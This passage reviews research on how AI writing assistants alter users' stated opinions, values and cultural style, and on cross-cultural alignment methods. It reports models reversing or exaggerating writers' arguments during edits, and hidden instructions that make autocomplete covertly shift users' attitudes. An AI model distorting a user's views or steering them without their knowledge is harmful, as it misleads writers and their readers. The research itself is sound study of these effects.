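Labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain the fall in Tradition from 30% to 9%, and readers can check the published examples themselves. It is less clear whether other models would do the same, since GPT-4 did all the rewriting and is now an old model.

Newer models also lose people's stances, though often in another direction. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, gave nine models a proposition for debate and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Each model wrote an argument for the stance, then read the argument without access to the earlier exchange and tried to identify the stance. Across 112 propositions, no model recovered the assigned stance more than 70% of the time under default settings.

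OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recovered the stance 59% of the time overall. It almost never lost a strong stance, but it recovered simple agreement only 15% of the time and simple disagreement 14%. Its most common error was turning a moderate position into an extreme one. The overall rate rose to 78% when GPT-5.4 checked its work against the stance and used more reasoning effort.

This test had the model draft from a label, with no human draft to preserve, and some of the errors arose when the model read the argument rather than when it wrote it. It still helps interpret the rewriting experiment. GPT-4.1, which is more closely related to the model used there, kept strong disagreement 90% of the time. If GPT-4 could also argue against something when asked, the softening in its rewrites probably came more from how it interpreted "constructive" than from an inability to write an opposing comment. People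 with qualified views face a different problem, because a model can misstate their position by making it either weaker or stronger.

### The same values in different words

The 2025 study by Shahid and colleagues found no convergence in wording or overall meaning, which is compatible with the 2026 results. It compared only writers who held the same stance on the same thread, so it could not detect convergence between stances. Much of the convergence in the 2026 data is between stances, as opponents' comments take on the values that supporters already favored.

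Wording is also a poor guide to values. "Every couple deserves the same legal protection" and "A neighbor's wedding takes nothing away from mine" share no words, but both express Universalism. A model with a large vocabulary can appeal to the same value in hundreds of ways.

Measures of meaning have a different weakness, in that they can miss a change of opinion. To compare two texts, software converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and calculates how similar the lists are. Texts about the same subject get similar lists. A comment for same-sex marriage and one against it both mention couples, law, family and tradition, so they can score as close in meaning although they disagree. In the 2025 study, drafts and their rewrites averaged 0.67 on one such measure and 0.87 on another, where 1 means identical. The researchers took these scores as signs that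 GPT-4 could keep people's meaning. But on reading the texts, they found the 12 in which it had changed the writer's opinion.

### Grammar edits and neutral essays

Many people who ask for help with a text want it corrected and are not trying to sound constructive. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied such requests using 86 essays that university students wrote for or against self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their essays after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same feedback to three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku), with instructions that ranged from general revision to grammar correction.

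The students' own revisions changed the embeddings of their essays slightly and in various directions. The models' revisions generally changed them more, and in much the same direction for every essay. Some of the models' edits also reversed an argument. One student had written that since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked only to revise the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

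According to the paper's summary, models significantly alter the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar, but this depends heavily on what else they receive. On one embedding measure, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 when the models received only the draft. When they also received the expert's feedback, the figure was around three times as high, at 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. The feedback included advice on claims, evidence and reasoning, and the models followed it to some extent as well as correcting the grammar.

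The paper's results for "minimal" edits need a similar correction, because the prompt told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, not to make minimal edits. On a second embedding measure, with no feedback, those rewrites moved the essays by 0.24 with GPT-5-mini and 0.35 with Gemini, compared with about 0.05 and 0.04 for grammar edits. Asking a model to correct an essay and asking it to rewrite one have very different effects, and a single button labeled "improve" hides that difference from the user.

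Rewriting also made the text less personal. In edits described as minimal, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, and many of those removed were first-person. If someone opposes a policy because of something that happened in their own family, such an edit can remove that reason even if it keeps their conclusion.

In an experiment from the same paper, 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of people without access. Among those who had the model write much of the text, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the group without access. This increase is relative, so if 20% of the essays written without access were neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 34%.

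The experiment randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, so the results do not prove that the model made people neutral. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more inclined to let a model write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. The heavy users' own comments are more informative. They described their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the other group described theirs, but were about equally satisfied with them, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

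### The pull towards American style

Autocomplete can change how people write without offering a full rewrite. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI. The others saw GPT-4o's suggestions of up to ten words whenever they paused, and could press Tab to accept one.

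The similarity between Indian and American texts, on an embedding measure, averaged 0.48 when neither group had suggestions and 0.54 when both did. To see which group had moved towards the other, the researchers also compared texts written with suggestions in one country with texts written without them in the other. Suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to Americans' natural style than they brought Americans' writing to Indians'. Both effects were small, but the first was about twice as large as the second.

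A simpler demonstration used a classifier trained to guess whether a text's author was Indian or American. It was right 91% of the time on texts written without suggestions and 84% of the time on texts written with them. On the emails, which contain no festivals or dishes that would reveal the writer's nationality, its accuracy dropped from 83% to 60%. Guessing "Indian" every time would have scored 55%, since 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian. Corrected grammar does not appear to explain the drop, because the suggestions did not reduce Indian writers' errors any more than Americans'.

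For the food task, the model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and for the festival task it was always Christmas. Most Indians chose a different topic, but the suggestions still affected how they described it. One participant writing about Diwali without the model mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family, lighting earthen lamps and honoring cows. Another, writing with the model, mentioned lights and sweets, family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". In Schwartz's terms, this looks like a shift from Tradition to Benevolence, as in the comments on same-sex marriage, although this task did not involve an argument. However, Agarwal and colleagues did not label values, and two essays by different people can differ for many reasons.

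The paper also reports that the tool benefited Americans more, which is true only in the limited sense that they gained more speed from each suggestion they accepted. The suggestions cut Indians' average writing time by 35% and Americans' by 30%, a difference that was not significant. Indians accepted more suggestions, though, and about 53% of the text in their essays came from the model, compared with 42% for Americans.

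The researchers suggest that Indians also had to correct the suggestions more often than Americans, which would be a further burden, but their evidence is weak. Indians changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%. To test this gap, the researchers drew 100 random samples from each group's tasks and treated the 100 results as separate observations. But drawing more samples from the same essays adds no new information about the writers. The spread of those samples (4.2 points for Indians and 4.8 for Americans) indicates the uncertainty in each percentage, and the 4.1-point gap is well within it.

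### What style tells readers about the writer

A rewrite can also leave the argument intact and change only the impression of who wrote it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues looked for signs of this in more than 880,000 texts, most of them Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts dating from 2018 onwards. For each month, they measured how much the texts varied in the complexity of their writing. In all three collections, the variation declined after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

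The decline in variation over time may have causes other than language models. It began before ChatGPT in the research abstracts, and the amount of machine-written text in the news articles did not predict the later decline. The researchers therefore also ran a controlled test, in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 2,000 stories and abstracts from before ChatGPT, following ordinary requests such as rephrasing or fixing the grammar. The rewritten texts varied less in most combinations of model, request and text type, and the statistically significant reductions ranged from 21% to 50%. Variation rose slightly, but not significantly, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

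Sourati and colleagues conclude that the models changed the style and kept the core meaning, which seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues. Both teams rely on embeddings. Sourati and colleagues found that 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95, and they took this as evidence that the meaning was preserved. Abdulhai and colleagues saw the essays move across a map of embeddings and concluded that the meaning had changed. Neither measure can settle whether an argument still has the same conclusion, and reading individual edits is better evidence on that question. Stories and research abstracts also contain fewer political or moral positions for a model to change than a comment on same-sex marriage does.

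The most relevant result for divisive issues is that rewriting made writers' political party harder to detect. The researchers trained classifiers to tell Democrats from Republicans using texts by authors whose party was known, then applied them to rewritten versions of the same texts. Accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where guessing would score 0.49. The classifiers more often labeled authors as Democrats, including authors who were Republicans. Rewriting also made authors look older, more often male, and more concerned with morality, but less empathetic. The drop in empathy is surprising given GPT-4's tendency to favor Benevolence. Rewriting may add language about caring for others while removing the personal phrasing that makes an author sound caring.

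The classifiers were trained only on unedited human writing, but they had to assign a party to a model's formal prose too. Some of the lean towards "Democrat" may therefore reflect how they handle unfamiliar text rather than anything political in the rewrites. The test also used older models. Human readers might react differently, and might not notice a writer's politics in a rephrased sentence at all.

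## Can writers protect their views by reviewing what the tool produces?

British writers in a 2025 experiment could edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and 77% of the time they changed nothing. Readers who knew nothing about the AI then saw these writers as more extreme, more confident and better educated than they did when reading the writers' own paragraphs. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment and four follow-ups, with 2,939 writers and almost 20,000 readers in all. The paper uses "distortion" to mean such a difference in how readers see a writer.

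Most writing tools rely on users to review the text and change or discard it before anyone else sees it. This safeguard is weak if users approve text that misrepresents them.

### What writers approved and what readers saw

In the main study, a sample of 1,501 adults matched to the UK census on age, gender and race each gave their views on three political propositions, drawn from a pool of 100 with equal numbers leaning left and right. One proposition in the pool was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. Writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers then gave the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph to a model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o), which produced a paragraph of similar length. Writers edited the model's paragraph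 until they felt it reflected their opinion, then chose between it and their own.

Writers edited 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually changing a few words. They preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, with no preference in the rest. Saving effort can't explain their preference for the AI text, because they had already written a paragraph themselves. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own text did.

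If they were right about that, "distortion" would be the wrong word. Plenty of people find it hard to put an opinion on paper, and a model might express it better than they can. Röttger and colleagues checked by comparing readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident the writer was. Readers' impressions were less accurate when AI had helped.

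Each of 10,017 readers rated ten paragraphs on 29 aspects of the text and its writer. The main comparison left out AI paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own, since few people would send those. On a 100-point scale, AI assistance made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions (4.3 elsewhere in the paper) and 7.8 points more confident, and made their paragraphs seem 23.4 points more informative. It also made writers seem friendlier, more optimistic and less angry.

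Readers' guesses about the writers' background changed a great deal. The odds ratio for seeming more educated was 5.3, so a 50% chance that a reader would place a writer above a given level of education would rise to 84%. The odds ratios for seeming to have a higher income and for seeming to be a native English speaker were both above 4. Someone writing in a second language may well welcome this.

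The change in extremity is slight for any one paragraph, but the AI versions made hesitant writers seem much more confident, which the average doesn't show. When a writer's own paragraph was at the 10th percentile for perceived confidence, the AI version seemed 18.3 points more confident, compared with 2.6 points at the 90th percentile. Chance exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because a paragraph that happened to draw harsh raters will score better on a second try whatever the model does. But the overall spread in perceived confidence also narrowed. Uncertainty can be part of a person's stance on a divisive issue, and a tool that makes everyone sound sure removes it.

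Distortion was smaller when the model had more input from the writer. Across the 20 aspects that readers rated on a 100-point scale, the average distortion was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's rating and 10.2 when it had bullet points. When the model had the full paragraph, the average fell to 6.0 if it was told to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it. The choice of model made little difference, with averages for the three models between 8.6 and 8.8.

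### Warning the writers

The researchers also asked writers how they would feel about each kind of change, from 0 (not okay with it) to 100 (fully okay). Writers liked the idea of seeming clearer (81 on average) and more informative (73). They disliked the idea of seeming more extreme (35), yet they had approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme.

One possible reason is that they didn't know it could happen. In a second study, 669 new writers went through the same steps, and most had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing and again before choosing. Some messages warned of unwelcome changes, for example that "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Others described welcome changes or both kinds. None of the messages significantly changed how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it to their own.

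Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. That is true of ignorance about the general tendency, but the warnings did not tell writers whether their own paragraph overstated their view, or in which sentence. A writer could believe the warning, reread the paragraph and find nothing to fix. Writers may read their intended meaning into the paragraph, while other readers have only the words. The study also collected no reader ratings, so it can't show whether writers' edits brought the text closer to their views.

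### Changing the model's output instead

A third study tested whether the distortion could be reduced before the writer saw the text. It had 769 writers and 2,543 readers and used only bullet points as input, because these had produced the strongest push towards extremity. Without any intervention, AI assistance made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

The simplest remedy was to add 113 words to the prompt, describing the earlier findings and asking the model not to distort the writer's stance. The effect fell to 6.2 points, but this drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The paper calls the method ineffective, though the result is also compatible with a small benefit.

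The other remedy, reranking, had the model write several versions and let software pick one. It relied on two reward models (scoring models) trained on the reader ratings from the main study. The procedure had four steps:

1. The writing model produced ten candidate paragraphs from the writer's bullet points.
2. One reward model predicted the stance that readers would see in each candidate, *s*, from 0 to 100.
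3. The other predicted, from the bullet points alone, the stance that readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph, *t*.
4. The software calculated how much more extreme each candidate was than the target, δ = |*s* − 50| − |*t* − 50|, and chose the candidate with the lowest penalty.

The penalty was 0.688 × δ for a candidate that was too extreme and 0.448 × |δ| for one that was too moderate. The weights reflect the shares of writers who had objected to each kind of change. Suppose the target is 70 and three candidates score 85, 74 and 62. Their δ values are 15, 4 and −8, which give penalties of 10.3, 2.8 and 3.6, so the software picks the candidate that scored 74.

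Reranking cut the push towards extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, a fall of 54.6% before rounding. But the formula compares only distances from the midpoint, so a candidate at 30 would get no penalty against a target of 70, even though it argues the other side. Bullet points probably keep a model from changing sides very often, but a tool that used this method would still need a separate check on which side the text argues.

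Writers preferred the reranked paragraphs to their own in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% for ordinary AI paragraphs, probably because reranking also removed some of what they valued. It shrank the gains in perceived confidence and clarity by about 27% each and the gain in perceived knowledge by 17%. Readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find them confident and clear, so choosing paragraphs that seem less extreme tends to favor ones that seem less confident and clear.

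This shows a drawback of choosing among paragraphs written by a current model. A model trained to write clear, moderate prose might do better. But developers have little commercial reason to train one if they judge a tool by how often users prefer its text, as Röttger and colleagues point out.

### Do the distortions affect readers?

Two further studies tested whether readers act on these impressions. In the first, 802 readers played a game with real money. In each of four rounds, they read a paragraph and decided how much of 20 pence to give its author. They understood that the author would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers gave 1.56 pence more when AI had helped with the paragraph.

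In the other study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones did.

Both studies used 200 pairs of paragraphs with especially large distortions and 200 with especially small ones. AI text had a much greater advantage in the pairs with large distortions, at 2.49 pence and 2.87 points in persuasion. In the pairs with small distortions, the advantage was 0.58 pence, and there was no significant advantage in persuasion. According to the paper, the effects therefore seem to come from distortion by the AI rather than from AI assistance itself.

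The design does not quite support that conclusion, because the researchers did not assign distortion at random. They selected pairs by how differently readers had rated the two paragraphs, and the main study had found larger differences where the human paragraph was weak. Part of the AI advantage in the high-distortion set may therefore come from comparing competent prose with poor prose. The measure also averaged all 20 scales, including clarity and informativeness, so a paragraph could count as highly distorted, and win more trust, without misstating the writer's opinion.

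### When suggestions change the writer's mind

Reviewing a text can protect a writer's view only if that view does not change during the review. In the studies by Röttger and colleagues, people recorded their opinion before they saw any AI text. With autocomplete, writers may not have settled on an opinion by the time they see the AI's suggestions.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) started this line of research with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused. A hidden instruction made the model argue that social media was good for some participants' posts and that it was bad for others'. Each version of the model roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would take its side.

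In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants whose assistant had praised social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shifts were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the positive assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Few people noticed the slant. Even when the model contradicted their own view, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

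Haste explains only some of the effect on the posts. People who finished quickly followed the model's view more, but those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still favored it. A limitation of the survey is that the researchers asked people about their earlier opinions only after the experiment, when the assistant had already slightly affected their answers.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues closed that gap in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments, which had 2,582 participants. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favor testing. Others read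 a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing.

On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote alone. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not account for the shift. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. This group was self-selected, but in the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If that held here too, the people who accepted none were hard to persuade, which makes their shift more striking.

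The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes one participant who typed "In my view," which the model continued by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants who received suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the model's side, while those who wrote without them did not.

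Some participants were warned about the bias before they started and others were told about it straight afterwards, but Dolan reports that neither reduced the shift. According to Science News, about three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to each biased suggestion to work. The pop-ups in the British study had the same weakness, because they too were separate from the words they were about.

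Both experiments measured opinions soon after the writing, so they can't show whether the change lasts. They also don't identify its cause. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it. The suggested arguments may also be the ones that come to mind when the survey begins.

### Writing in reaction to suggestions

In interviews for *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people who had written about social media with an opinionated assistant watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking as they wrote. *Reactive Writers* describes a sequence of three steps. A suggestion interrupts the writer's train of thought, the writer decides whether they agree with it, and then they adapt it with their own words and examples.

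One participant said of the interruption, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The suggestions were also easy to agree with. Another participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Writers who honestly check each suggestion this way can avoid approving anything false and still let the model choose which true statements to include, and that selection can lead them away from what they meant to say.

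The participants felt in control throughout. One said, "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back," but also acknowledged having moved away from a neutral stance. Two participants described reading suggestions carefully at first and later pressing Tab before they had read the whole sentence.

Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, had about 4 times the odds of writing about it, or 1.65 times when counting only text they typed themselves. Some of this association must arise because the model continues what a writer has started, so someone already writing about addiction will get suggestions about it. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is firmer evidence that the suggestions influenced what people wrote. People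 with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to harms, and people with the positive one wrote more about staying connected.

Reading and judging the suggestions also used up most of the time that using them might have saved. People took about 31% of their text from the model but finished only 7.5% sooner.

### Biased by design, or just biased

The autocomplete experiments show what a deliberately slanted assistant can do, which is different from what an ordinary one does. When Jakesch and colleagues gave their model a single instruction at the start, its suggestions tended to follow the views of writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a reminder of the assigned position before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary autocomplete has no such reminder, and its suggestions would presumably shift toward the writer's view more often. A company or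 government that wanted to influence users could easily add such a reminder without users seeing it.

Ordinary models have leanings, though, even when told to be faithful to the writer. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, instructed nine models to draft or improve short posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). The models generally pushed posts in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

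The main analysis left out rewrites that crossed to the other side, on the assumption that a user would notice and reject them, so it covers the changes that are hardest to catch by review. The scores come from embeddings, which can be poor at detecting a stance, but these classifiers were trained on texts that people had labeled for or against each topic. The scores also moved as expected when the researchers gave the models a political viewpoint. A model's stated opinion only moderately predicted how it would edit (a correlation of 0.41). On atheism, the models gave favorable opinions but shifted posts against it.

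It is less clear whether ordinary assistants also change what users think. The closest evidence comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), which tested chatbots as thinking partners. In the study, 200 Americans advised strangers on dilemmas such as whether to take a better job in a city where a partner didn't want to live. Most first discussed one dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a control group read a fixed AI text about it. The chatbots' prompt named no values and told them not to make recommendations.

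After the conversation, participants gave more weight to personal values relative to social ones than the control group did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Most of the change was in Self-enhancement, the group of values that includes Achievement and Power. The change was gone by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI. The conversations took longer than reading the fixed text, so the effect may be partly due to the extra time spent thinking.

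The direction is unexpected because when GPT-4 rewrote comments on same-sex marriage and Islam, it added appeals to Benevolence and Universalism, which lie opposite Self-enhancement in Schwartz's circle. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the values a model adds to a text may not be the ones it encourages in the person using it.

### More neutral or more extreme?

The finding that AI makes writers seem more extreme appears to contradict earlier results. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy users wrote more neutral essays, and GPT-4's rewrites moved opponents of same-sex marriage towards the middle. The studies gave their models different tasks and measured the results differently.

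| Work | What the model received | Request | Judge of the stance | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahid and colleagues, 2026 | A draft, with the writer's country and stance | Make it constructive and balanced | The researchers | Opponents' comments became neutral or supportive |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, essay experiment | Whatever participants typed | Whatever participants wanted | GPT-4o | Heavy users' essays were more often neutral |
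| Liu and colleagues | A stance label | Argue for the stance | The model that wrote the text | GPT-5.4 often made moderate stances extreme |
| Röttger and colleagues | A rating, bullet points or a draft | Write, improve or rewrite a paragraph | Human readers | Writers seemed more extreme |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | A short post or argument | Improve it or draft from it, keeping the meaning | Classifiers | Towards one side, depending on the topic |

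The request probably explains much of this. A model asked to be "balanced" will add the other side's points, while one asked to explain someone's opinion will add reasons to support it. A paragraph with more reasons and fewer hesitations reads as a stronger opinion. The essay writers could ask for a whole essay on money and happiness without telling the model what they thought, so it would be natural for the model to discuss both sides.

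The choice of model is a weaker explanation. The essay experiment used GPT-4o-mini, and the British study used a version of GPT-4o, a closely related model. In the British study, Claude and DeepSeek also erred in the same direction as ChatGPT.

Measurement also affects the findings. Sorting essays into for, against and neutral misses a mild supporter becoming a fervent one, since both count as "for". An average on a 100-point scale can hide the opposite change, because it can rise even if a minority of writers have become noncommittal. The British average also covers 100 propositions from left and right, so it is little help in judging whether a model treats opposition to same-sex marriage differently from support for higher taxes.

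A writer who checks an AI draft for rudeness may also approve a stronger opinion than they hold, because a text can become gentler and more partisan at once. The British readers found AI-assisted writers friendlier and less angry, but also more extreme. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports a similar combination on Reddit, where political comments became more slanted but more civil after ChatGPT's release. That analysis is only loosely comparable, because it estimates the effect of the release, not of AI use by particular people.

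A single leaning can also push different writers in different ways. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this with a simple formula, in which a model turns an opinion *x* into

*f*(*x*) = *m* × *x* + (1 − *m*) × ν

Here ν is the opinion the model leaves unchanged, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the writer's own opinion that survives. Suppose *m* = 0.8 and ν = 0.7. A mild supporter at 0.6 comes out at 0.62, slightly more extreme. An opponent at 0.2 comes out at 0.30 and a firm supporter at 0.9 comes out at 0.86, both more moderate. Researchers who studied only opponents would conclude that the tool softens opinions, while those who studied only mild supporters would conclude that it hardens them. The formula can't explain the whole British result, however, because pulling everyone towards one point tends to bring opinions together, whereas making writers on both sides more extreme requires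 pushing them away from the middle.

The same paper uses the formula to show why small changes that pass review can add up. In its model of a social network, people repeatedly update their opinions by averaging their original view with the views their contacts appear to hold in AI-edited posts. Suppose everyone starts at 0.4, slightly against, and gives their original view a weight of 0.2. With the values above, one edit moves a post from 0.40 to 0.46, which few people would notice. But each reader then shifts a little and writes the next post from the new position, and the tool edits that post too. Opinions settle at about 0.53, slightly in favor. This assumes that everyone uses the same tool, which is unrealistic for most platforms, and that readers take every post as its author's real opinion, which they normally do.

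## Where do current methods of cross-cultural alignment fall short?

A model's ordinary leanings may change what people write. One possible remedy is cross-cultural alignment, which aims to replace those leanings with those of the writer's own culture. Some methods tell the model where the user lives, some train it on survey answers or text from a country, and some combine several models that represent different communities. Most bring a model's survey answers at least somewhat closer to those of the people it is supposed to represent. There is much less evidence that they help a model rewrite someone's comment without changing the opinion in it.

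### Telling the model where the user lives

The best-known test of cultural prompting, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; since published in *PNAS Nexus*), compared five OpenAI models with survey answers from 107 countries and territories. The comparison used a map that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from ten survey questions, on subjects such as the importance of God, trust in other people and whether homosexuality is justifiable. A country's average answers determine its position on the map. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular ones.

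The test had three steps:

1. The researchers asked each model the ten questions as "an average human being" and placed its answers on the map.
2. They asked again, now telling the model that it was an average human being born and living in a particular country.
3. They measured how far each set of answers was from that country's real position.

With GPT-4o, naming the country cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and the distance to Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36. It improved the fit for 71% of countries, compared with 78% for GPT-4 and 81% for GPT-4 Turbo.

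For the other countries, the prompt didn't help or made things worse. GPT-4o's default answers were only 0.20 from Finland's, but when the prompt named Finland the distance grew to 2.43, about as far as GPT-4o had been from the average country with no cultural prompt. The percentages also count countries rather than people, so Luxembourg, where the fit got worse, has as much weight as India.

Results for newer models are similarly mixed. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used a different survey to test eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on six countries. Cultural prompting moved seven of the eight closer to the intended culture. But the models had trouble with Japan and China, even though two of the models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

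### Reasoning like an anthropologist

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) had models answer as particular people instead of as a national average. The study matched 303 Egyptian participants in the World Values Survey with Americans of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. It gave the model these details and the person's region, then compared the model's answers to 30 questions with the real person's.

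An ordinary prompt asked only for the answer. The "anthropological" prompt first had the model consider how an insider and an outsider would understand the question, along with the person's circumstances, experiences, time and place. With GPT-3.5, this raised the share of answers that exactly matched the Egyptian participant's from 24.4% to 28.4%. A score that gives partial credit for near misses rose from 48.3 to 51.0. Both scores leave out questions that the Egyptian and the matching American answered identically, so the test was harder than the survey as a whole. Even with the anthropological prompt, the model got more than 70% of the remaining answers wrong.

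The method also made the fit more even across social classes and education levels, where the models had generally matched wealthier and better-educated people best. But the ordinary prompt left the model no room to reason, so some of the gain may come from the reasoning itself rather than from anthropology. Asking in Arabic did about as well, and in a separate comparison it raised GPT-3.5's exact matches from 23.4% to 28.6%.

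Prompting in the local language does not reliably improve cultural sensitivity either. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared prompts in English and the local language for seven countries and found practically identical average scores for cultural sensitivity (47.5%). The local language worked better for Spain, France and Germany, while English worked better for Turkey, Korea, India and Japan. One suggested explanation is that much of the detailed writing about non-European societies is in English, but this is only a guess, because the comparison covers just seven countries and the differences are a few points.

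### Training on survey answers

Developers can fine-tune a model on survey results, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They show the model a country and a question, and adjust it until the probabilities it gives the answer options resemble the shares of people who chose them. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports that this consistently beat plain prompting, even for countries and questions absent from the training data, but that new questions were harder for the models than new countries. This is a drawback for a writing tool because public arguments keep moving to questions that no past survey covered.

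The gains also don't carry over well to other tasks. In *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025), training a model on World Values Survey answers alone did little to make its outputs for different cultures distinct, and it weakened the model's factual knowledge and performance on other tasks. Adding short stories about everyday etiquette separated the cultures more clearly. A model can learn to predict survey percentages without learning how people who hold those views talk or behave.

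### Models built for one region

Several countries are building their own language models, partly hoping they will reflect local culture. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models made for Indian users with six general ones. When given ordinary prompts, every Indian model was farther from India on the cultural map than the United States was. With some other prompts, one of them, Sarvam-M, came closer to India than the United States was, but the general model its developers had started from was closer still.

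Sarvam-M gave one answer a near-certain probability on a survey question that divided Indians. When asked about military rule, 30% of Indians said it would be a very good way to govern and 17% said it would be very bad, but the model gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. That is also well above the 63% of Americans who chose that answer.

The researchers also tested knowledge of customs, and compared four Indian models with the general models their developers had adapted.

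| General model → Indian model | Correct on India | Correct on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only 46 questions were about India, so Sarvam-M's two-point loss amounts to about one question. Its drop in accuracy on Indian etiquette, from 61% to 35%, is harder to dismiss. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. The developers of several Indian models had machine-translated English instructions into Hindi, which teaches a model the language without much of the culture.

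A writing experiment with 115 Indians found the same problem in practice. Some wrote alone, and others had autocomplete from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Essays written with GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.56 to those written alone, compared with 0.58 for Sarvam-M. The analysis doesn't account for each person having written four essays, so even this small difference is uncertain. Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali as a festival, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs.

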